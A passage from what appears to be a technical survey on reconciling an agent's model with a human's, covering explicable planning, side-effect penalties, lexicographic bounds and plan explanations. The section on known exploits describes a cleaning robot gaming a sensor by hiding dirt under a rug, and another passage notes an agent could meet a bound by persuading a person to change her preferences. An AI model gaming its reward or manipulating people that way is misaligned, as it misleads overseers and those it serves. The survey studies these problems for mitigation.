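People may also be wrong about what the agent has done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. An agent with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping.

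Lang and Forré assume that a person judges behaviour by a list of features, each with a weight. Her feedback depends on the features she believes are present, while the true value depends on those that really are. If the agent knows both sets of features for each example, it can solve linear equations for the weights. But it cannot tell apart two sets of weights that would produce the same feedback on every example, even if they give some behaviour different true values. This ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are a linear combination of the features she believed were present in the examples.

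One of their examples describes code by four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator sees four pieces of code and misses the vulnerability in one of them. Because she never notices a vulnerability, her feedback is consistent with both a reward that favours vulnerabilities and one that penalises them.

A fifth piece of code, in which she does spot the vulnerability, resolves this. Suppose she scores it −8, and she gave 2 to an earlier piece with the same features because she missed its vulnerability. The weight for a vulnerability must be −10, the difference between the two scores, and the agent can correct the earlier score to −8. An agent that ignored her beliefs would have contradictory scores for two pieces of code with identical features.

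The agent can use a broader belief model than the exact one, provided that the broader model can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the exact one allows, and that the feedback still leaves no ambiguity about those values. But a broader model may leave more ambiguity, so the agent may need more examples. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and the basic theory assumes that the evaluator gives exact numerical scores.

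### Options the person didn't have

A demonstration is informative only relative to the alternatives the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. If the expensive packet was the only option she considered, her choice provides no information about her reward.

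Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in grid worlds with lava, running 24 trials of each kind with simulated demonstrations. Regret is how much less true reward the robot got than a robot that knew the human's real options. The "best option" is the best one in either the real or the assumed set.

| Robot's error about the options | Human had the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
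| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often behaved just as well despite the mistake. The first two averages cancel because swapping the real and assumed sets turns a harmful case into an equally helpful one.

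The last row includes a case with a regret of 24.7. The worst inferences occur when the human has only bad routes and the robot's assumed set contains her choice and nothing worse. She picks the route with slightly less lava, and the robot infers that she likes lava.

The robot can detect an error about the person's options from her demonstration only if she chooses something its model ruled out. Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming a larger set of options, which makes the worst case less likely, but most of their sets were random and not based on real human limitations. Explicable policy search largely avoids the problem because the person chooses between two clips the agent shows her.

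### Details the person didn't notice

People also simplify tasks so that they can plan. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She treats all the buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer may then conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

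Rane and colleagues built mazes of this kind and compared an agent that inferred only the reward with one that also inferred whether the person had noticed the shortcuts. In the hardest case, the simulated person reached her preferred goal in one of three mazes, because in the other two the only routes to it were shortcuts she hadn't noticed. The reward-only agent was confident that she preferred the other goal, but the agent that inferred both identified her preference correctly.

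It could do so because one maze let her reach the preferred goal without a shortcut. If that goal had been enclosed in all three mazes, she would have taken the same paths whichever goal she preferred, and no method could have recovered her preference from them. An agent that can choose what to observe should therefore look for situations where the person's suspected blind spot makes no difference.

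When 100 people watched the same paths, 70% inferred the right preference in the hardest case, and at least 98% did in each of the other three. The joint model's answers were closer to the participants' answers than the reward-only model's were. But the researchers had told both the participants and the joint model which detail a person might miss. Outside the experiment, an agent would first have to work out what that detail was.

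## Should the bound protect the agent's value or the human's?

Safe explicable planning puts a floor under the agent's value and then maximises value in the human's model. The two models can also trade places. In the reverse problem, the agent maximises its own value, and the floor is a share $\kappa$ of the best value in the human's model:

$$\max_\pi V_A^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_H^\pi(s) \ge \kappa\, V_H^*(s) \;\text{ for every state } s$$

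*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines explicable planning in a similar way. A plan is explicable if its cost in the human's model is close to the lowest possible cost in that model. The definition doesn't limit the plan's cost in the robot's model.

In the handover, the best value in the human's model is 100, so the floor is $100\kappa$:

| $\kappa$ | Policies allowed | Policy chosen |
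|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Far, detour, near | Far |
| 0.8 | Detour, near | Detour |
| 0.9 | Near | Near |

With $\kappa = 0.8$, the robot drives round, the same compromise it reaches with a floor of 85 on its own value. With $\kappa = 0.9$, only near placement is allowed, so the robot has to put the box down beside the full cup, despite a one-in-ten chance of a spill under its own model. Tightening the bound makes the robot less safe because the human's model, in which this plan scores 100, leaves out the water.

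A designer can also impose both floors. The detour satisfies both when $\delta = 0.85$ and $\kappa = 0.8$. When $\delta = \kappa = 0.9$, only far placement meets the $\delta$ floor and only near placement meets the $\kappa$ floor, so no plan satisfies both.

### Which model to protect

A floor on value in one model excludes every policy that falls below it, however well the policy scores in the other model. The objective only chooses among the policies that remain. The floor should therefore be set in whichever model is right about the danger. In the handover, that is the agent's model, because the person is wrong about a fact.

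The opposite case arises when the agent's reward omits something that matters. Suppose the person knows that the cup is full, but the designer forgot to penalise spills. The values might then be:

| Policy | Value in the agent's model | Value in the human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 100 | 40 |
| Far | 95 | 95 |
| Detour | 88 | 88 |

With $\delta = 0.97$, the robot may use only near placement, and it spills the water one time in ten. With $\delta = 0.85$, it chooses far placement, but only because the bound is loose enough to let the human's preference affect the choice. In the reverse problem, $\kappa = 0.9$ sets a floor of 85.5, which rules out near placement however high its value in the agent's model.

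This argument for protecting the human's model assumes that $r_H$ expresses what she wants. If $r_H$ is instead her belief about the robot's reward, the floor only keeps the robot predictable. An agent could also meet the floor by changing her model instead of its behaviour, for instance by persuading her that she had always wanted the far spot. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system's actions can shape people's later preferences and beliefs. It proposes that people's higher-level preferences, or *meta-preferences*, restrict which policies the system may use while it optimises an estimate of their well-being.

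It is often hard to tell which model is wrong. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road and could not get past them. The reward was fine, but the cars' model of the dynamics lacked the fact that edging forward makes the birds move, which developers later added. Someone watching the cars might have thought instead that the reward put too much weight on avoiding obstacles.

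An agent can test a belief about dynamics by watching what happens, but it can't observe the human's reward that way. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (2024) studies an agent that never sees its reward and can learn about it only by asking a person, and asking carries a penalty. The agent has to divide its effort between exploring the environment, learning the person's preferences and doing useful work. In the handover, looking inside the cup would settle the disagreement about spills, but no sensor could detect whether the person minds stretching.

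### Her reward with the agent's dynamics

Often each side is right about a different part. The person knows what she wants, and the agent knows what its actions do. The value to protect is then her reward under the agent's dynamics, here with one discount factor:

$$V_M^\pi(s) = r_H(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_A(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V_M^\pi(s')$$

Suppose she would count a spill as −500, as the agent does. By this measure, near placement is worth 40, far placement 30 and the detour 85. A floor of 0.9 of the best value is 76.5, which only the detour meets. In her own model, the same share forced the robot to put the box beside the cup. This measure also makes the calculation easier, because both values now depend on the same dynamics, and a linear program can enforce the floor from the starting state.

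But someone who thinks a spill is impossible has no reason to decide how bad it would be. If her reward for a spilled delivery is 0, near placement is worth 90 and becomes the best plan again. The agent would have to ask her about an event she doesn't expect.

The human's reward may also contain her beliefs about dynamics. For example, the supervisor rewards the left switch because she thinks it is safe, and no reward on the switches works for both her model and the agent's. Her reward already reflects where she thinks an action leads, as in the confusion of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues study, so replacing her dynamics with the agent's doesn't correct the mistake.

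### Side effects within an allowed loss

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, apply the mixed approach to harm that the agent's model leaves out. Their example is a robot that pushes a box across a rug and dirties it, because its model covers only the time taken. The agent keeps its own dynamics and task reward, and learns a separate penalty for side effects. It then minimises the expected penalty $N^\pi$ without losing more than a fixed amount of task value, the *slack* $d$:

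$$\min_\pi N^\pi(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_A^\pi(s_0) \ge V_A^*(s_0) - d$$

The task takes priority because these side effects are unwelcome but not dangerous. If avoiding the rug makes the job take ten times as long, the owner may prefer a dirty rug. Measuring time and side effects separately also avoids having to convert minutes into cleaning costs.

A longer version of the work, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), shows how to calculate the slack once the agent has learned which actions cause side effects. The method disables all of those actions, plans again, and takes the difference between the values of the original and new plans. In one test task, a car receives a penalty of 1 for a fast move and 2 for a slow one, and splashes water if it crosses a puddle fast. If its route has three puddles and no detour has a lower penalty than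 slowing down, crossing them slowly adds 3 to the total penalty without discounting, so the slack is 3. If no plan is left after disabling the actions, the side effects are unavoidable and the slack is infinite.

The experiments used 15 by 15 grids, with five layouts for each task. The penalty for pushing the box was 10 over one kind of surface and 5 over another. The penalty for splashing a puddle was 10 with pedestrians nearby and 5 otherwise. The agent learned these penalties from an oracle that stood in for a person, and a predictive model extended them to new situations. The table gives the results for tasks in which the agent could avoid all side effects.

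| Feedback | What the oracle does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction after 500 queries |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action with a side effect | Large reduction after 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severe side effects | Mild side effects go unlearned |
| Corrections | Stops the agent and gives a better action | Few samples needed |
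| Demonstrations | Performs the task itself | Unreliable, but better than no feedback |

Demonstrations worked poorly because the agent treated every difference from its own plan as a side effect and learned nothing about states that the oracle didn't visit. A weighted sum of task reward and penalty also did poorly when the penalty was learned, but sometimes came close to the best possible result when the penalty was perfect.

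Saisubramanian and colleagues also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated amount. More slack generally meant fewer side effects, and the cost of the task hardly changed. When side effects were unavoidable, they set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost, and strict approval did worse because it doesn't distinguish mild side effects from severe ones.

All of this depends on what the agent can represent. When the researchers removed the surface type from the state, the robot couldn't tell rug from bare floor and learned less well. The method will also use all its slack even for a tiny improvement. In the researchers' example, doubling the loss from 25% to 50% of the best value might remove only three units of penalty.

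Giving the task priority can lead the agent to disregard the person's feedback completely. In one comparison in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), an agent that learned from approvals ignored them and returned to its original policy whenever the revised policy exceeded the slack. That may be acceptable for rugs, but the 2020 survey warns against using the slack method for safety-critical harm. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) protects the person instead, by putting a hard limit on side effects. In tests on the same two tasks, where side effects were avoidable and the limit was zero, the penalty fell nearly to zero for the box and to a small average for the car. For the box, the method needed about 1,700 training samples to recognise side effects almost perfectly.

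### Slack for each action

Some planners enforce the slack one action at a time. The 2022 paper describes a rule from Wray and colleagues that lets each action lose at most $(1-\gamma)d$ in value. This limit can exclude the plan the slack was meant to allow.

With $\gamma = 0.95$, each action may lose only a twentieth of the slack. But the first step round the rug commits the robot to the longer route and loses the whole slack at once, so the rule blocks it, as it would block the detour in the handover. Side effects still fell in the experiments, which suggests the planner was less strict than the formula. Wray and colleagues note that the limit can be relaxed in practice.

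A looser limit on each action can allow a large total loss. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that if every action may lose up to $\tau$ of the most important reward, the total loss can approach $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, that is $20\tau$.

In the worst case, the agent never finishes. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes a maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. A common learning method accepts any action whose value for the first objective is above a threshold. Without discounting, arriving later is worth as much as arriving now, so every action passes and the agent can put off arriving forever. With discounting, only actions at the end of the route can reach the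 full value of the goal. If the threshold is that high, the agent concentrates on the goal and ignores the tiles. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the whole policy, using gradients that improve one objective without lowering the more important ones. In this kind of maze, their method found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time in 4 of 10 training runs.

In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein apply the slack to the whole policy. They solve one constrained problem for each objective, in order of importance, and cite a proof that applying slack to each action can produce a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. In a simulated search for survivors, small changes in the slack for each action caused sudden jumps in travel time and fuel use, while slack for the whole policy allowed a finer balance.

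The finer balance requires random choices. In their smallest example, one route is worse than the other by 1 on the main objective, so with a slack of 0.3 the agent may take the worse route 30% of the time. This is a sensible compromise for fuel, but in the handover a robot that chooses randomly could occasionally take the dangerous option.

### Penalties for known exploits

If the designer knows how an agent might cheat, a constraint can target that behaviour directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests this with a cleaning robot on a 5 by 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts every cell that doesn't look dirty, so both methods earn reward. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

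Osei trained one agent for 500 episodes on the sensor's reward and another for 800 episodes on the same reward with an added penalty of 2. The penalty applied each time the agent covered dirt, and once more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The second agent also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning.

| Final policy | Sensor reward | Dirt delivered (of 4) | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
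| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalty and demonstrations | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The sensor couldn't distinguish the two agents. The penalty works against covering cells because covering one gains 1 from the sensor but incurs a penalty of 2. It works less well against holding on to dirt, because that penalty applies only at the last step. With the study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away is worth less than 1 now, so picking up dirt early and never delivering it still yields a net gain. This may be why the second agent finished with a unit of undelivered dirt, as Osei's accounting implies, although the paper describes the gaming as eliminated.

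That accounting is the study's main theoretical result. Every piece of dirt that the sensor stops seeing is either delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands. Over an episode, therefore,

$$\text{rise in sensor reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{number of penalised events}$$

If a hard limit allowed at most $K$ penalised events, the true reward could never fall more than $K$ below the sensor's rise. Unlike a bound on expected value, this would hold in every episode. But a robot that does nothing also satisfies the limit, and Osei tested only the fixed penalty. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because the first agent's sensor reward of 23 implies that three cells had stopped looking dirty, but the accounting for the same agent gives two.

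The experiment used one layout, and the designer already knew both exploits. The demonstrations also mattered. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote them in the agent's memory, and the agent's performance fell back towards the first agent's despite the penalty.

### Firm rules and learned norms

*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) separates rules an agent must follow from social norms it can break with a penalty. Written safety and legal rules define the permitted actions in each state. If the agent picks any other action, the system carries out the closest permitted one. The system learns the norms from data on human behaviour. An agent that breaks one loses *reputation*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its later positive rewards. Losing reputation also makes negative rewards up to twice as large. Reputation recovers while the agent behaves well. If a rule and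 a norm conflict, the rule takes precedence.

In a grid world with a lawn, each step costs 1 and the goal is worth 100. The rules keep the agent on the grid, and walking on the grass violates the norms. The table shows how the discounted returns of three routes depend on how many steps the agent needs to regain its reputation.

| Steps to recover | Worst route across the lawn | Milder route across the lawn | Route round the lawn |
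|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **86** | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | **75** | 67 |
| 8 | −7 | **73** | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | **67** |

With fast recovery, the agent walks straight across and has its full reputation back by the time it reaches the goal. The penalty for breaking a norm therefore depends on how soon a large reward follows and has little to do with the harm done. Slower recovery fixes this in the example, but the designer has to find the right setting for each task, as with the weight in a weighted sum. Only the written rules give a firm limit. In the handover, a rule against putting anything down next to a full cup would apply regardless of the values the two models assigned to near placement.

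### Limits on distance from a reference policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually limit how much the model's behaviour changes, rather than how much value is lost. They maximise a learned reward while keeping the model close to a *reference policy*, the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in explicable policy search. The calibrated planner of Bakshi and Bose similarly limits how far its search departs from an equal weighting of the proposals.

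Limiting the agent's distance from its existing behaviour is useful when that behaviour is acceptable but nobody trusts either model's values. The limit preserves abilities that the learned reward doesn't measure. It also leaves the agent less room to exploit errors in that reward, since the gap between learned and true reward grows with distance. But the usual distance measure doesn't account for where the reward is unreliable.

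Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The median variance of their scores for the preferred response, on a scale from 1 to 20, ranged from 3.8 on chat to 5.1 on safety questions, or a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this variance was harmless, because some models scored everything higher. The variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores averaged 2.37 on chat but 0.09 on reasoning.

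They define *risk* as the chance that training produces a policy no better than the reference policy under the true reward. In one example, the reference policy chooses at random among three possible responses. The worst response has the least certain score and sometimes appears to be the best. Optimising the estimated scores alone did worse than the reference policy in 39% of 1,000 simulated cases. Taking the uncertainty into account lowered the figure to 0.15%.

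The method changes how the limit measures distance. Let $x$ be the change in the probability of each response and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the reward errors. The variance of the estimated gain is then $x^\top \Sigma x$, and the limit becomes

$$\tfrac12\, x^\top \Sigma\, x \le \varepsilon$$

If the errors are independent, changing the probability of a response whose score has a standard deviation of 2 uses 16 times as much of the limit as the same change for one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy can therefore change most for the responses whose scores are most reliable. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for small changes, no other limit of this quadratic form gives a lower risk.

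The proof assumes normally distributed errors centred on the true reward, but ten reward models trained on the same labels can all repeat the labellers' mistakes. If everyone who compared clips of the handover thought the cup was empty, the models would all score near placement highly, and the limit would treat that score as reliable. This definition of risk also measures how often training makes things worse, but not by how much.

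### When no plan meets both bounds

In the handover, no plan satisfies both floors when $\delta = \kappa = 0.9$. If the designer relaxes only one, the reduction must be large, with $\kappa$ falling to 0.30 to allow far placement or $\delta$ to 0.40 to allow near placement. Lowering both a little, to $\delta = 0.88$ and $\kappa = 0.85$, allows the detour. A planner can find this compromise by maximising the smaller of the two shares, which is 0.85 for the detour, 0.40 for near placement and 0.30 for far placement. This method treats the two models as equally trustworthy, so it isn't suitable if one of the floors protects someone from harm.

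The alternative is to rank the bounds. In Tercan and Prabhu's procedure, the agent checks whether it can meet the most important bound, then adds the others in order until no plan satisfies them all. It keeps as many of the top-ranked bounds as can be met together. Slack methods avoid incompatible bounds by setting each limit relative to what is still achievable. Miura and colleagues prove that a planning problem with slack always has a solution if some policy is certain to reach the goal and never reaching it has an infinite cost on the main objective.

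A solution may still give the lower-ranked model very little. If the robot first applies $\delta = 0.9$, only far placement remains, and the best value still available in the human's model is 30, so a floor at 0.9 of that is only 27. Strict priority goes further, because no gain on the second objective can make up for any loss on the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which no single number can represent a person's preferences in an MDP, so the reward needs two ranked components.

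Asking can show that one of the bounds is unnecessary. If the person says that she doesn't mind stretching, the robot can drop $\kappa$ and use far placement. Suppose the robot would otherwise take the detour, which is worth 12 points less to the agent than far placement, and there is an even chance that she doesn't mind. Asking then gains 6 points on average, so the robot should ask when the penalty for interrupting her is smaller than that. The kind of feedback the robot requests can matter too. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method that chooses different kinds of feedback for different parts of the task. The method reduced both avoidable and unavoidable side effects in four simulated domains.

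Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent, designed by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, that first looks for a plan that changes nothing the person might care about. If there isn't one, it asks which features it may alter, and if the side effects are unavoidable, it stops. Stopping is reasonable for a robot arm holding a box, but could be dangerous for a car on a motorway. Stopping in the handover would also violate both floors, so the designer has to permit it as an exception.

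The person can also change the environment, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call *environment shaping*. The agent shows her examples of what it plans to do. She picks the change, such as removing a rug, that most reduces the side-effect penalty, net of the cost of making it. The agent replans, and the change stays only if it reduces the side effects and the agent can still do its task within the slack. The procedure never makes the side effects worse, but it may not reduce them enough if none of the available changes helps. In the handover, she could move the cup, and near placement would then be worth 100 in both models and meet any pair of bounds.

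## Should the agent meet expectations or correct them?

The planning methods described so far change the agent's behaviour to suit the human's model. The agent can instead keep its plan and change the human's model. If the robot tells the person at the table that the cup is full, she will no longer expect it to put the box down beside the cup.

### Explaining a plan by correcting the human's model

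*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* describes this kind of explanation as *model reconciliation*. The agent chooses a plan $\pi$ that is optimal in its own model. It then gives the human a set of corrections, $\mathcal{E}$, that make the same plan optimal in hers:

$$C(\pi,\, M_H + \mathcal{E}) = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi',\, M_H + \mathcal{E})$$

$C$ is a plan's cost in the specified model. Most of this work uses deterministic planning, where a model is a list of facts about the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. A correction adds or removes one fact.

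Most differences between the two models would be irrelevant to the plan, so the agent need not list them all. A *minimally complete explanation* is the shortest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in the human's model. A weaker kind of explanation covers only the actions in the plan, which shows the human that the plan will work but not that it is the best one. After a short explanation, a correction that justifies a later plan may make the earlier one look suboptimal again.

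*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimality. In hybrid systems, which mix discrete choices with continuous change, no algorithm can find an optimal plan in every case.

### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

An agent that conforms gives up some of its own value, and an agent that explains takes up the human's time. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, present a planner called MEGA that weighs one against the other. The plan must work in the agent's model and be optimal in the human's corrected model. Among the combinations that meet both conditions, MEGA minimises

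$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha\left(C(\pi, M_A) - C^*_A\right)$$

The first term is the number of corrections. The second is a weight $\alpha$ times the plan's extra cost to the agent over its best plan. With $\alpha = 0$, the agent explains as little as possible and behaves as the human expects. With a large $\alpha$, it follows its own best plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it.

In their demonstration, a robot is inside a collapsed building and a commander is outside with an old map. The route the commander expects is blocked, so even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needs one correction. With a low $\alpha$, the robot clears some rubble to follow a similar route and has to report only the blockage. With a higher $\alpha$, it goes through a gap that the collapse opened, which is easier but takes three corrections to explain.

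The same sum applies to the handover if the agent's loss is measured in expected value. The models differ on two facts: the cup is full, and the robot earns the same reward wherever it puts the box. Suppose the person would assign a spill the same value as the robot does once she knows about the water.

| What the robot tells her | Plan she then expects | Agent's loss | MEGA's total |
|---|---|---|---|
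| Nothing | Near placement | 60 | $60\alpha$ |
| The cup is full | Detour | 12 | $1 + 12\alpha$ |
| Either spot earns the same | Far placement, tied with near | 0 | 1 |
| Both facts | Far placement | 0 | 2 |

The robot's choice changes at $\alpha = 1/60$, or about 0.017. Below that, it puts the box beside the full cup and says nothing, accepting a one-in-ten chance of a spill to avoid saying one sentence. Above it, the robot uses far placement and tells her about the reward. It doesn't need to tell her about the water as well, because MEGA breaks the tie in the agent's favour.

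On the maps in Chakraborti and colleagues' study with people, the robot also had a useful middle option. On average, its best plan had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, a *balanced* plan had a cost of 8.5 and needed one, and the expected plan had a cost of 16 and needed none. At these averages, the robot should follow the expected plan if $\alpha$ is below 0.13, the balanced plan between 0.13 and 0.5, and its own best plan above 0.5. The averages come from different sets of problems, so they only illustrate the pattern.

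MEGA finds these options by searching through versions of the human's model. It starts with her current model, makes one correction at a time, and solves a new planning problem for each version. It can stop at the first version whose best plan is also the agent's best, because more corrections would only lengthen the explanation. If the models differ in ten ways, there are 1,024 possible versions. On modified problems from planning competitions, the search took between 1 and 45 seconds with two differences and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes with ten.

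### How people judge expected plans

In the earliest experiments, people labeled a robot's actions one by one. Zhang and colleagues filmed a robot building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the others, so the plan that took the robot the least effort could seem roundabout. For each action, viewers marked whether it helped to build the tower. A plan's explicability was the share of its actions marked as helping.

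The planner predicted these labels with a model trained on hand-labelled plans for 23 problems. Thirteen people then judged an explicable plan and the agent's optimal plan for each of eight new problems. They saw a purpose in 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the optimal plans. On average, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for overall comprehensibility and the optimal plans 6.92. The researchers had picked problems in which the optimal plan was likely to be puzzling, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

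Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether distance from an expected plan predicts such judgements. Twenty licensed drivers watched simulations of a self-driving car and marked each action as explicable or not, which gave 159 scored plans. The drivers also answered eight questions about how the car should behave. The majority answers became the human's model, except on two questions that divided the group. The model therefore describes a typical driver and may not match any individual participant.

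The researchers measured each plan's distance from the expected plans in three ways: by the actions it used, by the links between one action's effects and the next action's requirements, and by the states it passed through. Two plans can match on one measure and differ on another. For example, a plan to change lanes and then signal uses the same actions as a plan to signal first, so the distance between them is zero on the first measure, but they pass through different states.

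A statistical model based on the three distances explained 90% of the variation in scores for the car and 75% for a delivery robot. These figures seem to describe the fit to the training data, so the tests on new problems are better evidence. Ten people gave the explicable plan a higher score than the optimal plan in all 13 car problems, and nine people preferred the explicable plans in eight delivery problems.

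But in these tests, the expected behaviour was often also the better behaviour. The delivery robot's optimal plan carried drinks and electronic devices on one tray, where a drink might spill on the devices. The expected plan made separate trips. People may have rated the shared tray lower because it surprised them or because it was a bad idea, and the scores don't distinguish between these reasons.

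### How people give and use explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* describes a first study in which people did the explaining. Each participant saw a robot's route on a correct map and had to justify it to a teammate with a faulty map by marking corrections. The 12 people in one group mostly marked every difference between the maps. The 10 in the other group were asked to give as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes, some comparing the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

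In the second study, 27 people took the commander's role. Each saw 12 maps, which they knew might be out of date, and decided whether the robot's route was the best one. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The researchers also threatened a penalty of 400 points for approving an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study, but no comparison group went without explanations.

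Some routes were best on the participant's own map, some were best for the robot, and some were balanced between the two. People asked for explanations much less often when the route was best on their own map. They asked at about the same rate for the other two kinds. The researchers had predicted this because both kinds look suboptimal to someone with the old map.

These comparisons rest on very little data. The figure in Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati's *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, the 2019 version of the MEGA paper, uses 13 responses to expected routes and 12 to balanced ones, too few to show that two rates are equal. The reported total of 382 responses is also puzzling, since 27 people with 12 maps each could give only 324.

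### Does a higher value mean a more acceptable plan?

Safe explicable planning treats the human as a rational observer. Its ranking of plans predicts her reaction only if she can estimate each plan's value, expects the agent to choose the best one, and finds a plan less surprising the closer its value is to the best plan's.

The commanders did not behave quite like that. They asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best on their own map. This may have been sensible caution. A right answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one, and an explanation took away 5 points, so asking raised the expected score if it increased the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points, even without the threatened penalty. They also didn't ask in 20–25% of cases where the route was not the best on their map, which is harder to reconcile with a rational observer.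 Chakraborti and colleagues think they probably failed to notice.

Some people asked about nearly every unexpected route, others rarely did, and few were in between. A human's model with a single weight or bound would suit neither group well.

If the result for balanced routes holds up, it poses a difficulty for any method that looks for compromises. In the handover, the detour is worth 85 in the human's model and far placement only 30. But if people react to whether a plan is the one they expected, and not to how far it falls short, the robot gives up 12 points by choosing the detour and still surprises the human as much as far placement would.

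A common way to relax the assumption is to suppose the human is *noisily rational*, so that she expects each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta V_H}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, she gives near placement a probability of 82%, the detour 18% and far placement less than 0.1%. With $\beta = 0.01$, the probabilities are 42%, 37% and 21%. With the same values, far placement would astonish her in the first case but hardly surprise her in the second. A designer who knows only the values can't tell which case applies and would have to estimate $\beta$ from the human's responses.

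The robot experiments on safe explicable planning included no user study, so they don't settle the question. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) reports a study that comes closer to measuring acceptance, in which 18 people described a strategy for the board game Risk and then rated AI-generated plans. They rated plans constrained to follow their strategy as better aligned with it than plans from systems that ignored or opposed it. Because a stated strategy describes what the player wants, this result supports respecting people's wishes but provides little evidence for matching their predictions.

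### Expectations that change as the agent acts

People learn from watching, so Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, let the human's model change during the task. For example, someone who sees a robot fly will expect it to fly again, even if she didn't know it could.

Their method, *active explicable planning*, starts with a probability for each model the human might have. After every action, it raises the probability of models in which that action makes sense. An action's score is the probability that it begins a plan the human would expect at that point, and a plan's score is the average of its actions' scores. The agent maximises a weighted combination of the plan's score and its cost.

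In one example, a heat-sensitive robot collects valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor doesn't know about the sensitivity and expects the shortest route. When the robot avoids a long corridor beside the fire, she can guess why, and from then on she expects it to keep away from the flames. The robot's most efficient plan would next take a short passage near the fire, which would now confuse her. The active plan makes a small detour instead. A planner that treats the human's model as fixed would miss this, because she expects the detour only after seeing the robot's first move.

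Hanni and Zhang tested the idea with 60 people, who watched a taxi choose four guests to collect. Distant guests paid double. The researchers said it was early morning so that people would expect light traffic, but the traffic was heavy. Each person saw one of three schedules, one guest at a time, and after each guest reported what they thought the traffic was like.

| Schedule | Payoff | Explicability score | What viewers came to believe |
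|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the taxi | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed |
| Expected at the start | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light traffic |
| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy traffic |

The active schedule reduced the payoff by about a fifth and corrected people's expectations. A bound of 0.8 on the taxi's payoff would just allow this schedule but exclude the one people initially expected. Viewers of the active schedule reported a lower mental workload than viewers of the taxi's best schedule ($p = 0.016$). The evidence for a lower workload than with the expected schedule was weaker ($p = 0.064$).

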